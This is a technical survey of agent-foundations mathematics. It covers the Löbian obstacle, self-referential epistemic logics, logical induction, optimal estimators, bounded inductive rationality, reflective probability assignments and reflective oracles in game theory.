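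The parent can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. If we add □φ → φ to PA for every φ, where □ still refers to proofs in PA, the resulting theory proves that PA's theorems are true, but not that its own theorems are true. After n repetitions, an agent using the resulting theory can approve a chain of n successors, each with a weaker theory than the one before. Extending the construction to infinite ordinals still does not allow an endless chain, because each successor's theory has a lower ordinal level and every decreasing sequence of ordinals ends.

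Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found a way around this in 2013 by constructing an infinite sequence of theories, each of which can trust the next but not itself. Trust in the next theory depends on a condition that each theory can verify for any particular number, but not for all numbers at once. In their example, the condition is that the number does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. This has the strange side effect that the theories prove set theory is inconsistent, which is false as far as anyone knows. Few people would want to build an agent with such beliefs, even though it could approve successors forever.

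Limiting the length of proofs helps only in individual cases. For any particular φ and k, PA proves "if φ has a proof of at most k symbols, then φ". If there is such a proof, PA proves φ itself. If not, PA proves that none exists, since there are only finitely many strings of at most k symbols to check. But the parent would need a separate proof for every action its successor might consider, and the direct way to find each one is to repeat the successor's entire search.

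### Logics of knowledge for agents that refer to themselves

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, argues that the same obstacle makes the standard logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent. The proof of Löb's theorem still works if we replace "is provable" with "the agent knows", as long as four conditions hold:

- If the agent knows φ and knows "if φ then ψ", it knows ψ.
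- If the agent knows φ, it knows that it knows φ.
- The agent knows every theorem of the logic.
- For any φ, there is a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if the agent knows ψ, then φ".

The standard logics satisfy the first three conditions, and a self-referring agent satisfies the fourth. S5 (the most common logic of knowledge) and Hintikka's S4 also have the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. The agent therefore knows "if I know φ, then φ" for every φ. Löb's theorem then implies that the agent knows every φ, and the axiom implies that every φ is true, including contradictions.

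KD45, the standard logic of belief, allows false beliefs but not contradictory ones, so an agent can't believe 0 = 1. That makes "if I believe 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" a theorem, because its first half is always false. The agent believes this theorem, so by Löb's theorem it also believes 0 = 1, which the logic rules out. Ahrenbach finds the same problem in a system by Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann that combines knowledge and belief.

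Without self-referring sentences, all these logics are consistent. Ahrenbach argues that we can't exclude such sentences, since people understand them and game theorists already use a self-referring definition of common knowledge, in which a fact is common knowledge if it is true and everybody knows that it is common knowledge. This comparison is weak, because possible-worlds models can satisfy that definition but can't satisfy "I do not know this sentence" if everything known is true. Ahrenbach's conclusion is more convincing for agents that reason about their own source code in arithmetic, where Gödel's diagonal lemma guarantees that self-referring sentences exist.

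Ahrenbach offers two weaker logics, which he calls Löb-safe. Both drop the second condition, so an agent may know something without knowing that it knows. They keep the axiom that knowledge is true and the rule that beliefs are consistent. Each also restricts belief. In one logic, an agent believes φ only if it does not believe that it fails to know φ; in the other, only if it does not know that it fails to know φ.

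These changes block the proof of Löb's theorem, but they don't remove the inconsistency. Let φ be equivalent to "the agent does not know φ".

1. Suppose the agent knows φ. Then φ is true, so the agent does not know φ, which is a contradiction.
2. So the agent does not know φ, which is what φ expresses. φ is therefore a theorem.
3. The agent knows every theorem, so it knows φ. This contradicts step 2.

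The argument does not use the condition that Ahrenbach dropped. It uses only the self-referring sentence and the assumptions that whatever the agent knows is true and that the agent knows every theorem. A similar sentence about belief also leads to a contradiction in both logics. Let φ now be equivalent to "the agent does not believe φ". If the agent knew φ, it would believe φ, but φ would also be true, so it would not believe φ. "The agent does not know φ" is therefore a theorem, so the agent knows and believes it. Given that belief, the restriction added in each logic rules out believing φ. So φ is also a theorem, and the agent therefore knows and believes φ, which is a contradiction.

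A consistent logic of knowledge for self-referring agents therefore has to drop something else. Provability logic drops the axiom that whatever is provable is true. Ahrenbach is unwilling to do this for knowledge because it "goes against the entire history of Western philosophical thought". But Robert Solovay also studied a logic that keeps this axiom, together with all the theorems of GL, and instead drops the rule that every theorem is provable. If PA proves only truths, this logic correctly describes provability in PA. Everything the agent proves is then true, but the agent can't prove this, so it can't use it when deciding whether to trust a successor.

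## Assigning probabilities to statements not yet proved

An agent with limited time for deduction still needs an opinion about sentences it has neither proved nor refuted. Coherent probabilities can't represent its uncertainty, because they give every theorem probability 1, even theorems nobody has proved yet.

No program can compute coherent probabilities over Peano arithmetic (PA). Some are limit computable, meaning that a program can output estimates that converge to them, but the estimates along the way may be very bad. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard for these estimates and an algorithm that meets it.

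Garrabrant and colleagues started from the usual argument for coherence, that someone with incoherent probabilities will accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who has calculated the 87,653rd digit of π can also win for certain against anyone who hasn't. To be safe from every bookmaker, a reasoner would have to be logically omniscient. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore only require the reasoner to be safe, in the long run, from bookmakers who can compute their bets efficiently.

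### A market in sentences

In a hypothetical market for shares in sentences, a share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. A reasoner that considers φ 60% likely must buy and sell these shares for $0.60 each.

Suppose shares of φ and its negation cost $0.60 each. A trader who doesn't know what φ means can sell one share of each for a total of $1.20. Exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the trader owes $1 and keeps $0.20. If the shares cost $0.40 each, the same trader can gain $0.20 by buying one of each.

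The formal version has three parts:

- The deductive process is a program that outputs a growing list of sentences. For example, its list on day n might contain every theorem that has a PA proof of at most n symbols.
- The market gives every sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 on each day n.
- A trader is a program that outputs a strategy for each day, which specifies how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices. The trader is efficient if it needs only polynomial time in n to produce the strategy for day n.

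Many shares never pay out, because PA neither proves nor refutes their sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's cash and shares under every assignment of true and false consistent with the sentences on the list and the truth tables for "and", "or" and "not". Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader who buys ten shares in φ at $0.20 and ten in ψ at $0.30 spends $5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, these shares are worth at least $10 under every remaining assignment.

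A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount, while its possible gains grow without limit. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at $0.50 forever and a trader buys one share every day. The trader risks $0.50 a day until the sentence appears on the list, and from then on it is certain to gain $0.50 a day.

A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for every deductive process, some program computes such a market.

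The definition also requires a trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. To see why, let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below $0.50". A share of χ is worth $1 if the price is below $0.50, because χ is then true, and nothing otherwise. Without this requirement, a trader could buy a share at any price below $0.50 and sell one at any other price, and it would profit whatever the market did. If the orders change continuously, they must pass through zero between buying and selling, so there is a price at which the trader does nothing.

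### The algorithm

On each day n, the algorithm works out what the traders would do and chooses prices at which they gain almost nothing.

1. **List the traders.** No program can tell in general whether another program runs in polynomial time. The algorithm therefore lists pairs of a program and a polynomial, and runs each program only for as many steps as its polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, it makes no trades that day. Every efficient trader is somewhere on this list, and on day n the algorithm uses the first n entries.
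2. **Cap their losses.** For each trader and each whole number b, the algorithm creates a version that scales down its trades so that it can never lose more than $b. If a trader exploits the market, its losses have some limit, so at least one of these versions trades exactly as the original does.
3. **Combine them into one.** The algorithm multiplies the trades of trader k with cap b by 2^(−k−b) and adds them all up. The combined trader can lose at most $2. If any efficient trader exploits the market, the combined trader does too, because the other traders' losses can't cancel out an unlimited gain.
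4. **Find prices at which the combined trader cannot gain.** The algorithm tries lists of prices until it finds one that is good enough.

Step 4 is easy when there is only one sentence. Suppose one trader buys 0.7 − p shares when the price is p, so it sells if p is above 0.7. Another buys 0.3 − p shares. If the traders have equal weights, their trades cancel out at a price of 0.5.

When there are many sentences, the order for each one may depend on all the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that suitable prices still exist. For each sentence the combined trader deals in, they adjust the price by adding the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, or subtracting the number it would sell. They then replace any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. By Brouwer's theorem, this adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged.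 At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't gain.

Brouwer's theorem does not show how to find these prices, and they may not be fractions that a program can write down. The algorithm therefore tries lists of fractional prices one at a time. For each list, it calculates the combined trader's gain under every assignment of true and false to the sentences involved. It stops at the first list where the gain is never more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars. Such a list exists because the trader's orders change continuously with prices, so fractions close enough to the exact prices keep the gain within this limit. Over all days, the combined trader gains less than $1, so neither it nor any efficient trader exploits the market.

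### What the prices learn

In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues list twelve properties that a good reasoner about unproved sentences should have. They designed logical inductors to have two of them, computability and resistance to efficient traders, and proved that the other ten follow. Most of the proofs describe a trader that would exploit any market lacking the property in question.

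Some of these properties concern the limits of prices. First, every price converges. If the price of φ kept falling below $0.40 and rising above $0.60, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high one, gaining at least $0.20 each time. Second, the limiting prices are coherent. For example, the price of every theorem approaches 1, and the prices of φ and its negation approach numbers that add up to 1.

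Third, if PA neither proves nor refutes φ, the limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. If it were 0, a trader could buy one share when the price falls below $1/2, another when it falls below $1/4, and so on. The trader would spend less than $1 in total but own more and more shares, each of which might still be worth $1.

Properties that concern the price, on day n, of the nth sentence in a sequence are more useful to a reasoner with limited time. Consider a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although PA cannot prove this for all inputs at once. For each particular n, PA can prove "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" by running the program, but this may take until day 2ⁿ or much longer. A logical inductor learns the pattern and, from some n onward, gives the nth sentence a price close to 1 by day n. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying shares in these sentences at low prices and waiting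 for the proofs. The same holds for any sequence of theorems that a program can write down efficiently, however hard they are to prove. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checks enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the rest.

If the program's output is hard to predict, the inductor still learns that the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" should add up to about 1. It also learns frequencies, so if no efficient method predicts certain remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10% and stays near there until the inductor has time to compute the digit. Such a reasoner can know exactly how the machine in Soares and Fallenstein's box works and still be unsure where the ball will come out.

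These probabilities can look badly calibrated even when they are right. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each cluster are either all true or all false, depending on a single remote digit of π. The right probability for each sentence is about 50%, but by the end of the cluster of 1,000, at least 90% of all the sentences so far are true or at least 90% are false. Later clusters can reverse this, so the fraction of true sentences may never converge.

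### Trust without proof

A logical inductor can partly avoid the limits that Gödel's and Löb's theorems place on an agent that relies only on proof. PA cannot prove its own consistency, but for each n it can prove that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. A program can efficiently list these sentences, so a logical inductor learns to assign the nth one a probability close to 1 by day n, long before it could check every string of at most n symbols. If PA proves only truths, the probability assigned to "PA is consistent" approaches a number strictly between 0 and 1.

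The inductor therefore never becomes certain of some true generalizations, even though it becomes certain of every instance. The philosopher Haim Gaifman had proposed that a good reasoner should become certain of a generalization once it has seen all the instances. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable reasoner that is coherent in the limit can meet this requirement, so they dropped it.

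Logical inductors also learn to trust their own later beliefs. Given that the price of φ will be above 95% on some later day, they assign φ a probability of at least about 95%. An agent that reasons in PA cannot make the corresponding general inference from "I will prove φ" to φ, because of the Löbian obstacle.

The guarantee only holds if the 95% cutoff is slightly blurred. To see why, suppose the cutoff is 50% instead, and let φ be the sentence "the price of φ on that later day will be below 50%". If the price will be at least 50%, φ is certainly false, so an inductor that trusted its later price would be wrong. With a blurred cutoff, the inductor can't tell exactly which side of 50% the price will be on, and it assigns φ a probability of roughly 50%.

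### How long it takes

None of these guarantees applies to any particular day. We could set every price to 0 for the first billion days, and the market would still be a logical inductor if its later prices were unchanged. So we can't use the criterion to decide whether to rely on today's prices.

A program could in principle find a k large enough for two copies of FairBot_k to cooperate, but no program can calculate in general how long to wait for a logical inductor's prices to settle. Suppose there were a computable function that took any theorem φ and any margin ε, and returned a day after which the price of φ is always above 1 − ε. We could then decide whether PA proves an arbitrary sentence φ by running two searches in parallel:

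1. Look for a PA proof of φ. If there is one, the answer is yes.
2. For each margin ε = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, look for a day after the supposed deadline on which the price is still 1 − ε or lower. If there is one, the answer is no.

If φ is a theorem, only the first search can succeed. If it isn't, the limiting price is below 1, so the second search eventually succeeds. We would therefore always get the right answer, which is impossible because no algorithm can decide what PA proves.

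This argument applies to every logical inductor, whatever its implementation. But it only rules out a method that works for all theorems. It leaves open whether there are useful bounds for narrower classes, such as sentences about programs whose running time we know in advance.

The paper gives no running time for the algorithm, which Garrabrant and colleagues call "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. They expect a trade-off between how much computation a market uses each day and how many days its prices take to settle, but leave the details open.

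A rough calculation shows how long the search for prices could take. Suppose the combined trader deals in only 20 sentences, and prices in whole cents are precise enough. There are about 10^40 possible lists of prices, and about a million assignments of true and false to check for each. Checking them all at 10^18 checks per second would take about 30 billion times the age of the universe. The search may stop earlier, but the number of sentences also grows as more traders join.

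A weaker inductor could need less computation. The construction still works if traders are limited to linear time instead of polynomial time, though the market then misses patterns that only slower traders can find. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest choosing a narrow subject and a small collection of fast traders, and using a standard method such as gradient descent to find approximately stable prices. In 2016, they wrote that whether this would work was an empirical question that "remains to be tested".

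Researchers hope that logical induction will be useful in the way that Solomonoff induction has been. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, but practical machine learning often combines many predictors and gives more weight to the accurate ones, as it does. A logical inductor adds traders that only correct inconsistencies, such as one that sells φ and its negation when each costs $0.60. The analogy gives some reason for optimism, but the theory can't be used to predict how well a version that needs little computation would work. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes the lack of effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for various tasks.

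A user also can't direct the algorithm to spend its time on sentences related to a question they care about, such as whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture).

### Estimates for a family of questions

MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced a different approach by Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at the institute. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, begins with a bet. A car passes with the license plate 7614829, and a friend offers you odds of 10 to 1 that the number is not prime. You can't factor it in your head, but you know roughly how common primes of that size are, and you can see that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it. This gives a probability of a little over 20% that it is prime, so you accept. (The number is 271 × 28,099, so you lose.)

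Kosoy's theory doesn't assign probabilities to all sentences. It starts with a family of questions and a probability distribution over them for each size k, such as random numbers with k digits. An estimator is a program that receives a question and outputs a number. Its error is the average of (estimate − answer)², where the answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A polynomial-time estimator P is optimal if every other polynomial-time estimator Q satisfies

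error of P ≤ error of Q + a small term that vanishes as k grows.

For example, cryptographers believe there are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Given only the output of a suitable function of this kind, no efficient program can guess a certain bit of the input noticeably better than chance. The optimal estimate is then always 1/2, which has an error of 1/4, compared with about 1/2 for always answering 1.

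Optimal estimates behave much like probabilities. Under suitable conditions, they are well calibrated, and the estimates for two mutually exclusive answers can be added. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem give nearly the same estimates on average.

Showing that an optimal estimator exists is harder. Kosoy proves that there is always one if the program may use an advice string, which is extra information that depends on the size of the question but not on the question itself. The advice can be the best short program for questions of that size. The proof doesn't help anyone build the estimator, since finding the advice may take a huge amount of computation or even be impossible for any program.

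For some problems, we can find an optimal estimator without advice. This requires a way to generate random questions efficiently, each with an estimate of its answer that is correct on average. The estimator then works as follows:

1. Generate a set of sample questions with their estimated answers.
2. Run every program up to a certain length on the samples, with a time limit.
3. Choose the program with the lowest total squared error and run it on the real question.

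The length limit grows only logarithmically, so the number of programs grows polynomially. The method is therefore efficient in theory, but it still tests every short program.

Other problems have no optimal estimator without advice. Suppose all questions of the same size k have the same answer. For any single size, someone could write the right answer into a program, and an optimal estimator has to do almost as well as every such program. An optimal estimator must therefore be almost perfect, so if no efficient program is almost perfect, no optimal estimator exists.

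Compared with logical induction, this approach has a clearer measure of success but covers far fewer questions. Checking whether a number is prime takes a known amount of time, so we know how to settle a bet on it. Kosoy doubts that "there are no odd perfect numbers" has a meaningful probability, because nobody knows how long it would take to settle a bet on it, or whether anyone ever could. A logical inductor gives this sentence a price too, but the price on any particular day may mean very little.

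The estimates also depend on the distribution. If the friend had searched for large numbers that look prime but aren't, the estimate for the same license plate should be much lower.

### Learning which promises to believe

Logical inductors and optimal estimators produce probabilities, but an agent also has to choose what to do. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies the idea of competing programs to choices. Its agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, the agent picks an option, estimates that option's reward as a number from 0 to 1, and then receives the actual reward. It can consult a list of programs called hypotheses, each of which outputs a recommended option and a promised reward.

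An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not be higher than its rewards on average in the long run. Second, it must have evidence against any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's estimate. To get this evidence, the agent must sometimes follow the hypothesis's recommendations, and the rewards it then receives must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

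Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure payment of 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 if a remote binary digit of π is 1. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises 0.6. The sure payment always yields that amount, so the agent can never build up evidence against the hypothesis and must eventually estimate that it will earn at least 0.6. Since the agent's estimates can't be too high on average, it must also earn at least 0.6 on average. If it can't predict the digits, it can only do this by taking the sure payment almost every time. If the payment were 0.4, a hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 0.5 would lead the agent to bet instead.

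Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but no more than the wealth it has.
2. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses its bid as the estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.
4. Every hypothesis gets a small allowance. In round n, for example, hypothesis number i might get 1/(n × i²).

A hypothesis that promises 0.9 for betting on digits of π loses about 0.4 each time it wins with a full bid, so it soon runs out of money. Its allowance adds up to an unlimited amount over time, so the agent never entirely stops testing it. But the total allowance per round shrinks toward zero, which limits how far the agent can overestimate its rewards. With the allowance above, the agent's estimates over the first 1,000 rounds are too high by at most about 0.012 per round on average. There is no similar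 limit on how long the agent can take to recognize a good hypothesis.

The auction only has to compare bids, not search for stable prices, so it takes far less computation than the logical induction algorithm. If each hypothesis takes time proportional to g(t) in round t, the agent takes longer by a factor that can grow as slowly as we like. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, except in trivial cases, the agent can't be as fast as the hypotheses it considers.

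A BRIA can also handle decisions whose payoffs depend on its own program. Suppose one option pays 1/2, while the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. No agent can know the value of both options and always take the better one, because the second is better exactly when the agent takes the first. A BRIA learns only from the rewards it receives. The second option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, so the agent learns to take the first almost every time.

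Two BRIAs that repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma can learn to cooperate, even though each cares only about its reward in the current round. But they can also end up defecting 99% of the time. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that BRIAs can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play in which each player earns more on average than it could guarantee itself alone.

Like the other two theories, this one gives no guarantee for a single question. Oesterheld and colleagues think no theory can tell us at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture. A BRIA also lacks the logical structure of a logical inductor's beliefs. It estimates only the reward of the option it picks and assigns no probabilities to sentences, so nothing requires it to treat φ and its negation consistently. It is an open question whether a stronger version of the criterion could also ensure coherence.

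## The objection that the models use infinite or non-constructive objects

Many logic-based models depend on objects that no computer could store, or that mathematicians have proved to exist without showing how to find them. People who object to this may have any of three complaints in mind:

- The object is infinite. A coherent probability assignment, for example, gives a number to each of infinitely many sentences.
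- The proof that the object exists gives no algorithm for finding it.
- The logic itself has no computational meaning. Classical logic accepts "φ or not φ" for every φ, even if no method can determine which half is true.

One of these complaints can apply to a model when the others do not. The set of even numbers is infinite, but a one-line program can decide whether a number belongs to it. A non-constructive proof can also help someone write an algorithm. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a search for approximate prices for a logical inductor will end, although it does not show how to find the prices.

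### A probability assignment that describes itself

The main target of the objection is a 2013 paper by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes its result as a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that no consistent theory containing basic arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences. If such a theory could, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which leads to a contradiction.

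Christiano's idea was to replace truth with probability. Let P(φ) be the number that an assignment gives to φ. The paper adds a symbol to the language, written here as Pr, so that sentences can refer to these numbers. The assignment should then satisfy a reflection principle for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1.

In other words, if the probability assigned to a sentence lies strictly between two fractions, the assignment gives probability 1 to the statement that it lies between them. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) illustrates the principle with the sentence W, "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%."

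1. Suppose P(W) is below 0.3. By reflection, the assignment is certain that Pr(W) is below 0.3, which is what W expresses. So P(W) = 1, which is a contradiction.
2. Suppose P(W) is above 0.3. The assignment is then certain that W is false, so P(W) = 0, which is also a contradiction.
3. So P(W) is exactly 0.3.

The assignment gives a probability of 100% to this value being between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and between any closer pair of fractions on either side of 0.3. But it also gives a probability of 30% to the value being very slightly below 0.3.

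### Which step is non-constructive

The paper proves that such an assignment exists for any consistent theory T that contains basic arithmetic and does not mention Pr. It does this by showing that some assignment agrees with its own description.

1. Take any coherent assignment P that gives T's axioms probability 1. List all the true sentences of the form "a < Pr(φ) < b" about P.
2. Let f(P) be the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to T's axioms and to everything on the list. There is always at least one. To find it, take a mathematical structure in which T's axioms are true, interpret Pr as P, and give probability 1 to every sentence that is true there.
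3. P satisfies the reflection principle exactly when P itself belongs to f(P).
4. By a version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some P does.

Applying Kakutani's theorem requires showing that mixing two members of f(P) gives another member, and that f satisfies a limit condition. If the assignments P₁, P₂, P₃, ... approach P, each Qₙ belongs to f(Pₙ), and the Qₙ approach Q, then Q must belong to f(P). The limit condition is why the reflection principle uses "<" instead of "≤". If P(φ) is strictly between a and b, then so is Pₙ(φ) from some point on. But values can approach 0.3 from below without ever being in the range "0.3 to 0.4 inclusive". In the online discussion, one author reports that the group tried ranges that include their endpoints, without success.

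The fourth step is the non-constructive one. Kakutani's theorem requires the space of assignments to be compact, which here means that every infinite sequence of assignments has a subsequence that converges. To find one, we could sort the assignments in the sequence into finitely many bins by their approximate values, keep a bin that contains infinitely many, and repeat with smaller bins. At least one bin must contain infinitely many, but no algorithm can identify such a bin in general, because however many assignments we have checked, all the rest could fall outside the bin we chose.

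Yudkowsky acknowledged that the group had not shown how to compute the assignment. He did not consider the Löbian obstacle solved. He wanted to see a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it.

### "About as uncomputable as possible"

In 2013, a critic on the forum LessWrong raised this objection to a longer paper on the Löbian obstacle, which included the probabilistic result. The critic argued that the paper was "about as uncomputable as possible" because it used the axiom of choice, so it was unclear how mathematical logic would help with practical computation. A defender replied that only one section was non-constructive and that the paper's other constructions were not affected.

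The reply correctly narrows the objection, but doesn't answer it for the probabilistic result. A constructive definition also doesn't make an agent useful. For example, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's infinite sequence of theories, in which each theory trusts the next, uses only constructive steps, but the theories prove that set theory is inconsistent.

A different weakness in the critic's argument is that using the axiom of choice to prove that something exists does not determine how hard the thing is to compute. The axiom allows a proof to make infinitely many choices without a rule for making them. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* also worked out that the 2013 theorem can be proved without the axiom.

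Another commenter mentions a further reason that the assignment is uncomputable. No program that always stops with a fraction as its output can give every theorem of PA a value above 1/2 and every sentence that PA refutes a value below 1/2. Suppose one did. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence S equivalent to "the program's output for S is at most 1/2".

1. If the output for S is above 1/2, PA can verify the run and refute S. The output should then have been below 1/2.
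2. If the output is at most 1/2, PA can verify that too and so prove S. The output should then have been above 1/2.

It would therefore not help to ask for 51% confidence in theorems instead of certainty.

But the critic's phrase is still an exaggeration, because some assignments that satisfy the reflection principle are limit computable. The reason is that a finite calculation can expose any violation. If P violates the principle, then P(φ) is strictly between some a and b while P(a < Pr(φ) < b) is below 1, and good enough estimates of these two numbers show this. The same is true of violations of coherence. A machine can therefore proceed as follows:

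1. Divide the possible values for each sentence into ranges, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2.
2. Go through the sentences in order and choose the lowest range for each that is still possible given the earlier choices. Keep returning to earlier sentences to choose narrower ranges within the ones already chosen.
3. Meanwhile, keep listing possible violations. If the violations listed so far rule out every assignment within the chosen ranges, move on to the next possible choice.

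If every assignment within some ranges fails, then by compactness finitely many violations are enough to prove it, so the machine eventually detects the failure. The 2013 theorem guarantees that the machine never runs out of possible choices. Each choice therefore changes only finitely many times, and the ranges converge to an assignment with the required properties.

Defenders of non-constructive work often argue that researchers must show that something exists before they can look for an algorithm. This example partly supports them, because the search relies on the existence theorem. But it also shows that an existence theorem may not lead to much, since the best possible algorithm here makes guesses that settle after an unknown time. Logical inductors do better, because a program can compute their prices, while some of the optimal estimators in Kosoy's theory do worse, because they need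 an advice string that perhaps no program can find.

### What the existence theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees at least one assignment, but there may be many, and some could lead an agent to choose badly. In a commenter's example, G is the sentence "Pr(G) is below 0.1". Option A pays $10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, while option B always pays $5. By the same reasoning as for W, P(G) = 0.1, so A is worth $9 on average. But there seems to be an assignment that satisfies the reflection principle, gives probability 1 to the agent choosing B, and gives G a probability above 0.5 if the agent chooses A. An agent with these beliefs values A at less than $5 and chooses B, as it expected. Another participant ran into similar problems and concluded that the principle is too weak here, because it does not constrain the agent's beliefs about what would happen if it took an action it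 is certain not to take.

The assignment also gives probability 0 to the reflection principle as a general statement, even though it gives probability 1 to every instance, as one of the authors explains. To see why, let H be the sentence "Pr(H) is below 1".

1. If P(H) were below 1, the assignment would be certain that Pr(H) is below 1, and so certain of H. So P(H) = 1.
2. If the reflection principle and the laws of probability held for Pr in general, the same argument inside the theory would give Pr(H) = 1, and H would be false.
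3. Since H has probability 1, the general claim has probability 0.

This matters for self-modification, because a parent needs the general statement to approve its successor's future reasoning.

Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* proposes a different account, in which some sentences get a range of probabilities instead of a single number. This account also has an infinite component, because its axioms are complete only with the ω-rule. The rule lets us conclude that every number has a property from infinitely many premises (0 has it, 1 has it, 2 has it, and so on), and no machine could go through them all.

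### Oracles that let agents model each other

Reflective oracles are the strongest defense of starting with an existence proof. They address the regress that arises when two players simulate each other. An agent with a reflective oracle asks the oracle about the other player's program instead of running it.

A question to the oracle consists of a program T, an input, a possible output α and a fraction p. The oracle answers "yes" if T outputs α with probability above p, and "no" if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. T can flip coins and consult the same oracle.

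The random answers prevent the usual contradiction. Suppose T asks the oracle whether T will output α with probability above 1/2, then outputs β if the answer is "yes" and α if it is "no". Either fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by flipping a fair coin, T outputs α with probability exactly 1/2, which is a case where the oracle may answer at random.

The oracle also answers queries about programs that may never stop. If T outputs α with probability 0.3, outputs β with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle answers as if α had some fixed probability between 0.3 and 0.5 and β had the remaining probability.

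An agent can estimate how likely its opponent is to take an action by asking the oracle questions that each halve the range of possible values. Ten questions narrow the range to less than a thousandth. The agent can also use the oracle to choose its own action. If one action is worth 0.7 and another 0.6, the agent writes a program that outputs the first action with probability ½(1 + 0.7 − 0.6) = 0.55, and asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, and either action is fine. This avoids the problem with ties that makes AIXI's exact choices hard to compute.

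Two agents that choose in this way play a Nash equilibrium, in which each action is a best reply to the other player's strategy. In matching pennies, each player shows heads half the time. If the first player were more likely to show heads, the second would always show tails, and the first would then want to show tails too. Modal agents have no equilibrium in this game. But in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that choose best replies both defect, while two FairBots cooperate.

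Agents that do not know each other's programs have to learn how the others play. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule learn to play approximately a Nash equilibrium in a repeated game, if their beliefs contain a "grain of truth". Roughly, this means that they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. It is hard to find a set of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that set.

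For the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, there is a small set of strategies that contains a best reply for any player who expects the opponent to use one of them. Each strategy in the set cooperates until some round t and then defects forever, or defects forever as soon as anyone has defected. But the set leaves out most strategies, including tit for tat. The strategies computable with a reflective oracle form a much larger set, which contains every computable strategy as well as best replies to beliefs about the set itself.

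In 2015, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced reflective oracles and used a non-constructive fixed-point argument to prove that they exist. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, the resulting probabilities seemed like they might lie outside the arithmetical hierarchy. But in 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that some reflective oracles are limit computable, which means an algorithm can produce successive approximations that converge to them.

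In the 2025 paper, Cole Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor extend the result from programs with two possible outputs to programs with any finite number, so that agents can have more than two actions. They also prove that a grain of truth exists in Kalai and Lehrer's setting, which the 2016 paper had suggested but not shown. Finally, they construct limit-computable strategies for players who do not know the rules of the game. With these strategies, in every computable game and for any margin ε, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of a best reply approaches 1 over time. The players use Thompson sampling, picking a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs and acting for a while as if it were true.

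### All the agents need the same oracle

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy objects that there are many reflective oracles and that the solution works only if all the agents use the same one. Someone would have to coordinate the agents' design to make them compatible.

Suppose two drivers each have to choose a side of the road. One reflective oracle may predict that both will drive on the left, and another that both will drive on the right. Each prediction is consistent if both drivers rely on it. But if the drivers use different oracles, each makes the best reply to a different prediction, and they crash. In a repeated game they might learn from this, but the theorems don't guarantee that they will, because a strategy that uses another oracle may not be among those a driver considers.

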